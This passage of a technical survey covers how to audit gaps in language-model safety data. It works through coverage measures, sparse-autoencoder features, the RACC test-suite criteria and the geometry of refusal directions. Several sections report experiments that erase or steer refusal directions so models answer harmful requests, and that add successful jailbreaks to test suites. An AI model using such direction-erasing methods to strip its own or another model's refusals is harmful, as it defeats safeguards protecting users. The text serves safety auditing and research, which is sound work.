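| RACC | Safety concepts derived from hidden states | Prompts in a test suite |
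| Coverage profile | Good responses | The probability that the model gives them |

### Counting harm categories

The simplest method is to write a list of harms, label every example in the safety data, and count the categories that appear. If $C$ is the list and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{list}}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{\big|\{c \in C : \text{some } x \in \mathcal{D} \text{ has label } c\}\big|}{|C|}$$

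The score depends on how finely the list divides requests into categories. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) uses two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench with 44 categories and ORBench-Toxic with 10. A dataset with one example for each SorryBench category would score 100%, while one with a hundred thousand examples in a single category would score 2%. Requiring a minimum number of examples per category would help keep the first dataset from scoring so high.

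Counting training examples by harm category wouldn't reveal gaps for harms that nobody listed. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that safety data built from human-designed categories can miss rare unsafe behaviours, so that training improves refusal mainly in the cases the categories include. A category can also look well covered when all its examples share the same language and format. Auditors can count by language and format too, as some audits of safety data do for language, but 44 harms, 20 languages and 10 formats would make 8,800 combinations. Olmo 3's 110,295 supervised safety prompts would average about 13 per combination.

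### Nearest neighbours in a reference pool

Hidden states allow a comparison without categories. The auditor collects a reference pool of varied harmful requests and checks whether each one has a training example nearby. "Nearby" needs a scale, and Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, take it from the pool itself. They designed their measure to test whether an image generator reproduces the variety of real images. With reference prompts $X_1, \dots, X_N$ in place of the real images and training prompts $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ in place of the generated ones, it becomes

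$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } Y_j \text{ has } \lVert Y_j - X_i \rVert \le \mathrm{NND}_k(X_i)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{NND}_k(X_i)$ is the distance from $X_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number. The reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the training data has two examples, at 0.5 and 1.5.

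| Reference prompt | Distance to nearest training example | Radius, k = 1 | Radius, k = 3 | Radius, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 11 | 9.5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| **Coverage** | | **3/6** | **3/6** | **6/6** |

With $k$ = 1, the training examples cover 0, 1 and 2 but are far from the other group, so coverage is 3/6. With $k$ = 4, coverage is 6/6, though the training data hasn't changed. The distant group has only three prompts, so each prompt's third and fourth nearest neighbours are in the other group, and its radius extends across the gap. A rare request type can therefore appear covered because the pool contains too few examples of it.

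The choice of pool matters as much. With $k$ = 1, dropping the prompts at 10, 11 and 12 gives a coverage of 3/3, while keeping them and adding prompts at 13, 14 and 15 gives 3/9. Adding near-copies of the covered prompts instead, at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, gives 0/9, because the copies shrink six of the radii to 0.1 and no training example is that close. An auditor should remove near-duplicates from the pool before measuring coverage, and a coverage figure means little without a description of the pool.

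Even training data that matches the pool perfectly doesn't score 100%. If both sets come from the same distribution, the points closest to a reference prompt are a random mixture of reference and training prompts. The training data misses the reference prompt only when the $k$ closest points all come from the pool. Naeem and colleagues show that the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

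which approaches $1 - 1/2^k$ when the two sets are large and equal in size. With $k$ = 1 a perfect match scores about 50%, and with $k$ = 5, their recommended setting for sets of 10,000, it scores about 97%. Unequal sets have different ceilings. For a pool of 10,000 prompts and a training set the size of Olmo 3's, the formula gives 92% at $k$ = 1.

In the example, with $N$ = 6, $M$ = 2 and $k$ = 1, the expected score for a perfect match is only 2/7, or 29%. The actual score is higher, at 50%, even though the training data misses an entire group. The list of uncovered prompts is more useful than the total for finding missed request types.

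Naeem and colleagues draw the radii around the reference points because outliers easily distort recall, an older measure that draws them around the other set, here the training data. Suppose we add one outlier to the training data at 30. Its nearest training neighbour is 28.5 away, and a circle of that radius contains the points at 2, 10, 11 and 12. Recall rises from 3/6 to 6/6, while coverage stays at 3/6.

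Coverage ignores how many training examples are close to a request. A single example at 1 covers the prompts at 0, 1 and 2 as well as a thousand examples there would. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) proposes counting the examples within each prompt's radius, dividing by $k$ and capping the result at 1. With $k$ = 2, the single example adds 1/2 for each of the three prompts, giving 1.5/6 before a final rescaling, compared with 3/6 under the original measure. The paper also cites a benchmark by Räisä and colleagues that found flaws in every existing measure of this kind, so an auditor would be unwise to treat any single score as exact.

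These distances also don't depend on the response in the training example, which might teach the model to comply, as some responses in Olmo 3's data do.

### Features inside the model

Distances between whole hidden states mix together everything a model represents about a prompt. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate the parts. It turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer vector $z = \sigma(xW)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds $x$ as $zW^\top$. It is trained to rebuild $x$ accurately with only a few entries of $z$ active at a time. Each entry is a *feature*, and researchers guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one feature that responds to questions about robbery and burglary, another to questions about cheating in exams, and another to the word "According".

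*Qwen-Scope* defines coverage as the share of target features that at least one example activates:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(\ell, f) \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some example } i \in D \text{ has } h_{i,f}^{(\ell)} = 1\big]$$

Here $h_{i,f}^{(\ell)}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates feature $f$ at layer $\ell$. A language model uses a description of each feature to score its relevance to safety training, and the target set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the features that score above a threshold. The Qwen Team used the measure to decide which synthetic safety examples to train on.

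Li and colleagues use a close relative, *feature activation coverage* (FAC). They first run a large pool of relevant text through the model and record the set of task-relevant features it activates, $F(P_Z)$. They do the same for the dataset they want to assess, which gives $F(Q_Z)$, and define

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F(Q_Z)|}{|F(P_Z)|}, \qquad F_{\text{miss}} = F(P_Z) \setminus F(Q_Z)$$

where $F_{\text{miss}}$ contains the features that the pool activates and the dataset doesn't. As written, the ratio can conceal a gap. If the pool activates features A, B, C and D while the dataset activates A, B, E and F, FAC is 4/4 even though C and D are missing. The set $F_{\text{miss}}$ shows the problem, and it is also what an auditor would want to read.

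The measure is sensitive to the threshold for calling a feature active. In the synthetic data that Li and colleagues made for detecting toxic prompts, coverage was 81.8% with a threshold of 0 and 40.7% with a threshold of 2.

Combinations of features are a harder problem, because coverage counts each feature separately. Suppose the bookshop's assistant has five target features: questions about endings, questions about culprits, summaries, films and Welsh. The training examples, all in English and about novels, activate everything except films and Welsh, so coverage is 3/5. If the shop adds two harmless examples, one asking in Welsh about opening hours and the other asking where the films are, coverage rises to 5/5. But there is still no example that asks in Welsh who the murderer is, and the assistant may well continue to answer that question. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language,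 too, whether an input was unsafe depended on the task and the text together.

Features for languages and formats might not reach the target set. A judge selecting features for their relevance to safety has little reason to keep one for Welsh, even though Welsh may well be what the safety data is missing. The Qwen Team itself describes coverage as a first-pass estimate, because one weak activation in one example counts the same as thousands of strong ones. This may not always matter much. When Li and colleagues weighted features by how often or how strongly examples activated them, their classifier's final performance changed by less than one percentage point.

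### Are clusters only a proxy?

Li and colleagues argue that clusters of raw hidden states are a poor substitute for feature coverage. To compare the two, they assign each feature $i$ to the cluster $\phi(i)$ that contains the largest number of the pool's prompts that activate it. Using clusters alone, a dataset would count as covering feature $i$ whenever any of its examples falls in $\phi(i)$.

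That can go wrong when one cluster contains several features. If the prompts about burglary and the prompts about exam cheating mostly fall in the same cluster, a dataset that contains only the cheating prompts will seem to cover burglary as well. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}}$ be the share of features that clusters wrongly mark as covered in this way, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the share on which the cluster method and the SAE disagree in either direction. Then

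$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} \;\ge\; 0$$

because every false "covered" is also a disagreement.

The proof is correct, but its result follows largely from how Li and colleagues define coverage. They define true coverage as the activation of SAE features, so the SAE is exact "by construction" and any other method can only match it or do worse. If they had defined coverage by clusters, the same reasoning would have made the SAE the proxy. The inequality also allows the clusters' error to be zero, so it doesn't show that clusters do badly on real data.

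The experiment is better evidence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to recognise toxic prompts, comparing different ways of choosing synthetic training examples under the same budget. They tested it on 2,853 real user queries, about 7% of them toxic, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 7 on this measure, and a perfect classifier would score 100. The classifier scored 38.97 without synthetic examples, 45.57 with examples written to fill underrepresented clusters, 50.61 with examples for randomly chosen SAE features, and 62.60 with examples for missing features.

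This large difference favours features over k-means clusters as a guide for writing new data. It doesn't directly measure how well either method finds gaps in refusal, because the model learned to classify prompts, not to refuse them. Part of the gain may also come from features having descriptions, which make it easier to write matching examples, while a cluster has no description until someone reads its contents.

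Treating SAE features as the truth is also a problem, because different training runs can find different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared their features. For the model Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features, by a strict test, with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. Both smaller SAEs rebuilt the hidden states nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose that changing only the random starting point produced substantially different features.

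Two audits of the same safety data could therefore report different missing features. Li and colleagues trained their SAE on about 113 million tokens, which is more than 50 million but well short of 500 million. However, the classifier's score stayed between 59.74 and 62.89 when they changed the number of features or how many could be active at once. Unstable features may also matter less than stable ones, since researchers cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that the unstable ones contribute little to reconstruction. An auditor can train several SAEs and trust a gap more if it appears in all of them.

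Retraining won't help with features that no SAE learns. An SAE reconstructs hidden states imperfectly, and it may never learn a feature for a request type that is rare in its training text. A cluster of raw hidden states could still contain that request type, so it seems better to use the two methods together than to treat either as a proxy for the other.

### RACC and the coverage of a test suite

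Software engineers measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program, for example by counting the lines of code that run. Researchers adapted the idea to small neural networks by counting the neurons that activate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues argue that neuron counts work badly for safety tests of language models, because most neurons have little to do with safety. In their experiments, the starting set of prompts already activated 99% or more of the neurons, so further prompts could barely raise the count.

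RACC, short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, is their replacement. They wanted a measure with three properties:

- Rewording a prompt that the suite already contains should not raise coverage.
- Adding harmless prompts should not raise coverage.
- Adding successful jailbreaks should raise it substantially.

The procedure begins with a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of interest. The researchers record each prompt's hidden state in layers 15 to 18, subtract the average $\mu_0$, and keep the first 64 directions from PCA. They treat each direction $v_j$ as a safety concept. A test prompt's score for a concept is its position along that direction:

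$$f_j(x) = v_j^\top\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

In Vicuna-7B, the prompts that scored highest on one direction were about making weapons, and those that scored highest on another were about harassing colleagues. The top prompts on a third direction were about deception, though they had two different labels in the benchmark.

Six criteria turn the scores into coverage. The simplest, *safety feature coverage*, is

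$$\mathrm{SFC} = \frac{\big|\{j : \text{some test prompt } x \text{ has } f_j(x) > \epsilon\}\big|}{\text{number of concepts}}$$

and each of the others is also a share of things that the test suite reaches.

| Criterion | What the researchers count, with their default settings |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Concepts on which some prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Concepts that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
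| Feature intensity coverage | Bands of scores that prompts reach, with ten bands per concept |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that contain a test prompt, out of 32 that k-means finds in the calibration set |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of concepts on which one prompt scores above 2.5 for both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with a test prompt more than 8 units from the centre |

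Suppose two test prompts score (6, 1, 3) and (1, 7, 3) on three concepts. Safety feature coverage is 2/3, because neither prompt scores above 5 on the third concept. Pairwise coverage is also 2/3, because neither prompt scores above 2.5 on both the first and second concepts. Pairwise coverage addresses the weakness in the bookshop example, where separate prompts activated features that never occurred together.

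Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested the design by starting with a suite of harmful prompts and adding equal numbers of different kinds of prompt. The table shows the average change in the six RACC criteria and five neuron-based measures across three chat models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench-Toxic | Neurons, ORBench-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
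| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-based average more than any other kind, which makes it close to useless for judging a safety test. RACC ranked the four kinds of prompt sensibly on both benchmarks, though on ORBench-Toxic rewordings raised its coverage more than half as much as new harmful prompts did. Some individual models were exceptions. For Vicuna-7B on SorryBench, jailbreaks raised the three criteria that treat concepts separately by 5.0%, less than the 7.1% from ordinary harmful prompts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, safety feature coverage started at 99% or 100%, so the fixed threshold of 5 was evidently too low for that model. The researchers offer a version that sets the thresholds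 from the calibration set.

RACC's average score also rose by 52% when the suite stayed at 100 prompts but drew them from ten categories instead of two. Another test selected half of the batches from a pool of successful and failed SorryBench attacks. Batches chosen with RACC's single-concept criteria covered 38 of the 44 categories on average, compared with 33 for those chosen with neuron-based measures.

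For anyone looking for unknown request types, the most important result is that coverage depends on which categories are in the calibration set. The researchers built the set from only two categories, then tested suites that shared both, one or neither of them. Average coverage was 10% lower with one shared category and 25% lower with none. They reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that a suite full of harmful requests may score low if nobody thought to put such requests in the calibration set, a weakness the set partly shares with a list of categories.

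RACC measures the coverage of a test suite rather than of training data. A suite could score highly on a model whose safety fine-tuning included none of the suite's requests. Someone could run the same formulas on a training set, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and rewarding successful jailbreaks makes more sense for a test than for a record of what the model has learned. A high RACC score is evidence that an audit was broad, but it doesn't show which failures came from missing data.

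### Probability placed on good responses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the word in yet another way. They ask why some pre-trained models improve more than others in later training, and their answer depends on how much probability a model already gives to good responses. If $\pi$ is a source of good responses, $\hat\pi$ is the model, and $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, their *coverage profile* is

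$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\big[\,\pi(y \mid x) \ge N \cdot \hat\pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

for a random prompt $x$ from $\mu$ and a random response $y$ from the source. This is the chance that a good response is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the source. Despite the name, a lower value is better. $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts in Best-of-N sampling, where a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring rule picks the best.

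The definition could also be applied to refusal, though their work isn't about that. Suppose the ideal model always gives the same refusal to ten harmful requests. The actual model gives that refusal with probability 0.2 for eight of them and 0.01 for the other two, so the ratios are 5 and 100. With $N$ = 10, the coverage profile is 2/10, because only two ratios reach 10. With $N$ = 4, it is 10/10.

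The two kinds of failure may need different fixes. If a model refuses a request 20% of the time, reinforcement learning has plenty of refusals to reward. If it refuses once in ten thousand attempts, training may never produce a refusal to reward, and supervised examples would probably work better. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if and only if the coverage profile is good. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, saying only that researchers believe it needs some form of coverage.

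The coverage profile doesn't show which prompts were in the safety data. A model may give a refusal high probability because it was trained on similar requests or because refusal generalized from different ones. The profile is also an average over prompts, so a missed request type that makes up one in 10,000 prompts can raise it by at most 0.0001. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the profile in general, because this would require the exact probabilities of the ideal source. An exception is a model trained to imitate another model whose probabilities are available. An auditor can instead measure the refusal gap directly by sampling responses and counting refusals.

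### Auditing without the safety data

Most developers don't publish their safety data, so an outside auditor can't calculate any of the training-data measures exactly. The auditor could instead use a public dataset, such as WildJailbreak or HH-RLHF, as a stand-in and look for harmful requests that are far from all of its examples. *Qwen-Scope* takes its seed examples from WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless prompts in direct and adversarial forms, and describes the seed set as a probe and not a full account of safety-relevant situations. Li and colleagues use HH-RLHF, which contains conversations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, as part of their reference pool.

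Comparing requests with public datasets can't establish a coverage gap in the model's own training. The developer may have private examples of requests that the public data lacks, or may have no examples of a request type that is common in WildJailbreak. Using several public datasets makes a finding less dependent on any one of them, but they may all lack the same request types. The method is most convincing when the developer says which public datasets it used.

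Auditors who have the model's weights from before and after safety fine-tuning can compare the two versions without any training data. For each prompt they can measure how far its hidden state moved,

$$d(x) = \lVert h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x) \rVert$$

and how much the refusal rate changed. In Jain and colleagues' small model, safety fine-tuning moved ordinary unsafe inputs to a new region and had little effect on requests with a held-out token. Harmful prompts that barely moved, and that the model still answers, would therefore be good candidates for missed request types.

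How far a request's hidden state moves during fine-tuning is also an unreliable measure of whether the training data covered that request. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse only political persuasion, its unsafe responses to other harmful requests almost vanished. Comparing the model before and after this training would have shown a large change for many subjects missing from the refusal data. A small change is ambiguous too, because the model may already have refused the request, or the data may have contained examples that taught it nothing. If the developer mixed safety examples with general instruction data, the comparison will include the effects of both.

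Neither substitute can therefore show with certainty whether the safety data covered a request that the model answers. They can only narrow the search to answered requests that look unlike known safety data or whose hidden states hardly changed during tuning. To confirm a coverage gap, the auditor needs the safety data itself or a developer willing to search it.

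## Choosing the layer, token position and features to cluster

Each prompt has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so an auditor has to choose which ones to compare across prompts. This choice determines what the clusters mean. For example, a harmful request that the model answers may lie among other harmful requests at one token but among harmless ones a few tokens later.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

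Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this pattern by comparing hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the prompt lacked the markers that chat software adds after the user's text. If refusal forms at those markers, the hidden state just before them might represent something other than refusal.

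The prompts were instructions without jailbreaks. The researchers formed two reference clusters from cases with the desired outcome, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it answered. They then took harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which reference cluster each group was closer to.

| Instructions | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
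|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token, whether or not the model refused them, and by refusal at the last prompt token. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped prompts by harmfulness in every model.

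Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The hidden states at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness but misrepresent some harmful requests as harmless, which the model then answers. To test this, they used steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in their slides, yet adding either one made the model refuse harmless instructions.

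The *reply-inversion test* separates the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No", so "Certainly" now meant that the request was harmful. The model answered "No" for a harmless request, such as making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

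This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding that direction also changed the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", but "No" is itself a word of refusal. The direction may simply promote such words, which could hide a change in judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, later tried to reproduce the steering result, with mixed success. Adding a harmfulness direction changed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, however, it changed none in a stricter test that matched the steering strength and compared the direction with random ones. The causal claim therefore looks more secure for some models than for others.

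Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters at the last instruction token to build a detector, *Latent Guard*, which classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. Persuasion was one of its best categories, and they describe its overall performance as competitive with Llama Guard's. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed, so an auditor may be able to recognise a request as harmful from the hidden states of a model that answers it.

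### Comparing the two positions

These results suggest clustering prompts at the last instruction token, then checking where each cluster's members lie at the last prompt token. Prompts that look like harmful requests at the last instruction token but like accepted ones at the last prompt token may fall in a refusal gap.

| Last instruction token | Last prompt token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
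| Harmful | Refused | A harmful request that the model refuses |
| Harmful | Accepted | A candidate for a refusal gap |
| Harmless | Refused | A candidate for over-refusal |
| Harmless | Accepted | A harmless request, or a harmful one that the model doesn't represent as harmful |

The measure $\tau$, the distance to the harmful average minus the distance to the harmless one, can be used at both the last instruction token and the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, the averages should come from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Suppose a request is 3 units from the harmful average and 8 from the harmless average at the last instruction token, so $\tau$ = −5. At the last prompt token, it is 9 units from the refused average and 4 from the answered one, so $\tau$ = +5. Because the sign changes from negative to positive, the request is a candidate for a type that safety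 fine-tuning missed.

The second check also helps with mixed clusters, which contain many refused requests and a few missed ones on the same subject, because the hidden states at the last prompt token can separate the two. The auditor still has to generate responses to confirm that the model answers, but reading a hidden state takes one pass through the model, while generating a long response takes hundreds. With a large collection, it makes sense to generate responses for the candidates first and then for a random sample of the rest.

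Clustering only at the last prompt token would be a mistake for another reason. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the hidden states really use there, with the *participation ratio*. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, but variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. At a marker near the end of the prompt, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four open models. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in the three models with reported values. Having fewer effective dimensions makes it harder to distinguish request types by topic or wording.

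The last prompt token has the advantage of usually being the same marker for every prompt. The last instruction token may be a question mark in one prompt and a word in another, and its hidden state varies partly because it represents the token itself. An auditor can reduce this variation by ending every prompt with the same punctuation.

The rule will miss some requests. In the HARC experiments, requests disguised as code scored low on both harmfulness and refusal before the reply began, so they would fall in the last row of the table. An auditor also needs labelled prompts to compute the averages, although an algorithm can form the clusters without labels.

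### One refusal direction or many

Using averages to compute $\tau$ assumes that one harmful group and one refused group are enough. Researchers disagree about whether one group is enough for refusal. Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on or off with a single direction, but they counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which measures whether a model refuses but not why.

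Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions by optimisation instead of averaging hidden states. A direction qualified if adding more of it steadily increased the chance of refusal, and if erasing it made the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones unchanged. They found whole *cones* of such directions:

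$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone contains every direction between them, including (0.6, 0.8). The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though larger cones contained more weak directions.

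Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one of a pair, the other often became weaker in later layers. They searched for directions that stayed equally strong when the others were erased, and found several. Erasing more of these at once made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the single averaged direction. This is strong evidence that refusal has several partly independent components. However, the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target responses, so the components may not correspond to different types of request.

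*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, compares request types by computing a direction for each of 11 categories. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, while others involved incomplete questions, tasks the model couldn't do, or requests that treated it as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and wrongly refused harmless prompts were almost perpendicular.

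Despite these differences, the directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates when the researchers added them to the model. The test set was balanced so that the model initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At high strength on Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless prompts. The direction for incomplete questions was less effective in two other models, raising refusals of harmful prompts to 65% in Llama-3-8B and leaving them at 50% in Qwen-7B. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For instance, one produced warnings about harm, and another produced statements that an AI has no body.

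A shared component could explain both results. On Gemma, the direction for incomplete questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.127 with the general safety direction, but pushing a hidden state 100 units along it still moves the state 12.7 units along the safety direction, which may be enough to cause a refusal. A shared component would also explain why the non-safety directions needed more strength to have their full effect. Erasing a safety direction reduced Gemma's refusals to 0–15% in the safety categories, but they remained at 34–45% in the four non-safety ones, which is further evidence of separate components.

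The cosine similarities depend partly on the method. Joad and colleagues used the same harmless prompts for most categories, so most directions share the same starting point. If two categories have averages at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their directions from a harmless average at (0, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. From a harmless average at (−1, −1), the directions become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Each direction also came from only 32 prompts per class. In one test on Qwen-7B, the researchers used five random seeds to draw small mixed samples from all 11 categories and computed a direction from each sample. Erasing that direction removed 17% of refusals with one seed and 64% with another.

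Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found two directions in Gemma-2-9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model's own instructions, with a cosine similarity of 0.252. For each category in turn, they then switched off the 250 SAE features most associated with it. Switching off the features for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Switching off the features for those questions reduced their refusals from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

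When Khindkar and Povarova added a direction for harmful requests to the model's activations on questions about its instructions, the model still refused but used more words about danger and illegality. The frequency of these words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. They fitted the directions on only ten prompts per category, so the exact angle between them means little, but the experiments on the model's behaviour support the distinction between types of refusal. They suggest clustering SAE features to find further types, but leave this for future work.

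Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but other directions may also control it. In an audit, a single direction can be useful for estimating whether the model will refuse, but it is a poor basis for dividing requests into types.

### What a single score can hide

Projecting hidden states onto one direction discards everything perpendicular to it and also weakens signals that are only partly aligned with it. Suppose the average hidden state of each category lies 10 units from the harmless average, along the category's own direction. Multiplying 10 by each category's cosine similarity from Gemma gives the distance that would remain along the general safety direction.

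| Category | Cosine similarity with the safety direction | Distance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crime assistance | 0.734 | 7.3 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.511 | 5.1 |
| Incomplete questions | 0.127 | 1.3 |

If harmless prompts vary by 3 units along the safety direction, crime assistance will stand out from them but incomplete questions won't. The auditor could also miss an unknown type of harmful request if its own direction is nearly perpendicular to the one they chose.

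Refusal directions also contain little information about subject. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts with 18 subjects and found that every refusal category included many of them. They then rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same subject, and rebuilt the directions from the new prompts. In the clearest case, they rewrote harmful requests as tasks beyond the model's abilities, and the resulting direction increased refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites had no such effect. The directions therefore seem to represent the reason for refusal more than the subject of the request, so two missed request types on different subjects could get identical scores.

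Harmfulness directions may preserve more of this variety. Zhao and colleagues found that these directions differed between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. Joad and colleagues did find 11 different refusal directions, but many of their categories had nothing to do with harm. Similarities between the directions for safety categories were often above 0.8.

The choice of prompts can also exclude useful features. Joad and colleagues selected refusal-related features by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. This method would leave out a feature active only on harmful requests that the model answers, though an auditor might need that feature to find a missed request type.

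### Four things to cluster

An auditor can cluster the hidden states themselves or something computed from them.

| Representation | What it keeps | What it discards | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | Everything represented at one token and layer | Other tokens and layers | The model's weights |
| Projections on safety directions | Estimated harmfulness or refusal | Most of the topic, language and format | The weights and labelled prompts |
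| SAE features | Components that people can often describe | Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct | The weights and an SAE for that model and layer |
| Shift between checkpoints | What fine-tuning changed | What the earlier model already represented | Weights from before and after tuning |

Raw hidden states are the safest starting point because clustering them doesn't require deciding in advance which differences matter. That also means the largest differences may have nothing to do with safety.

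SAE features make clusters easier to interpret. If one prompt activates features A, B and C and another activates A, B and D, they share two of four features, and an auditor can look at C and D to see how the prompts differ. Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many refusal categories and others specific to one or a few, such as legal disclaimers. Core features help little in telling request types apart, so an auditor could give rarer features more weight. Joad and colleagues read the features just before the reply, where they reflect the coming response more than the prompt. The last instruction token is probably better for finding request types. SAEs also aren't available for every model, and Joad and colleagues found no public one for their version of Qwen.

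The shift between checkpoints is the only one of the four that directly measures the effect of training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak. They fitted a linear rule for predicting each hidden state after tuning from the one before, $h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b$. The shift is then approximately

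$$h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}} \approx (W - I)\,h_{\text{before}} + b$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Singular value decomposition splits $W - I$ into perpendicular directions and gives each a strength $\sigma_i$. To count how many directions matter, Pan and colleagues found the smallest number $k$ whose squared strengths make up a chosen share $\eta$ of the total:

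$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \eta$$

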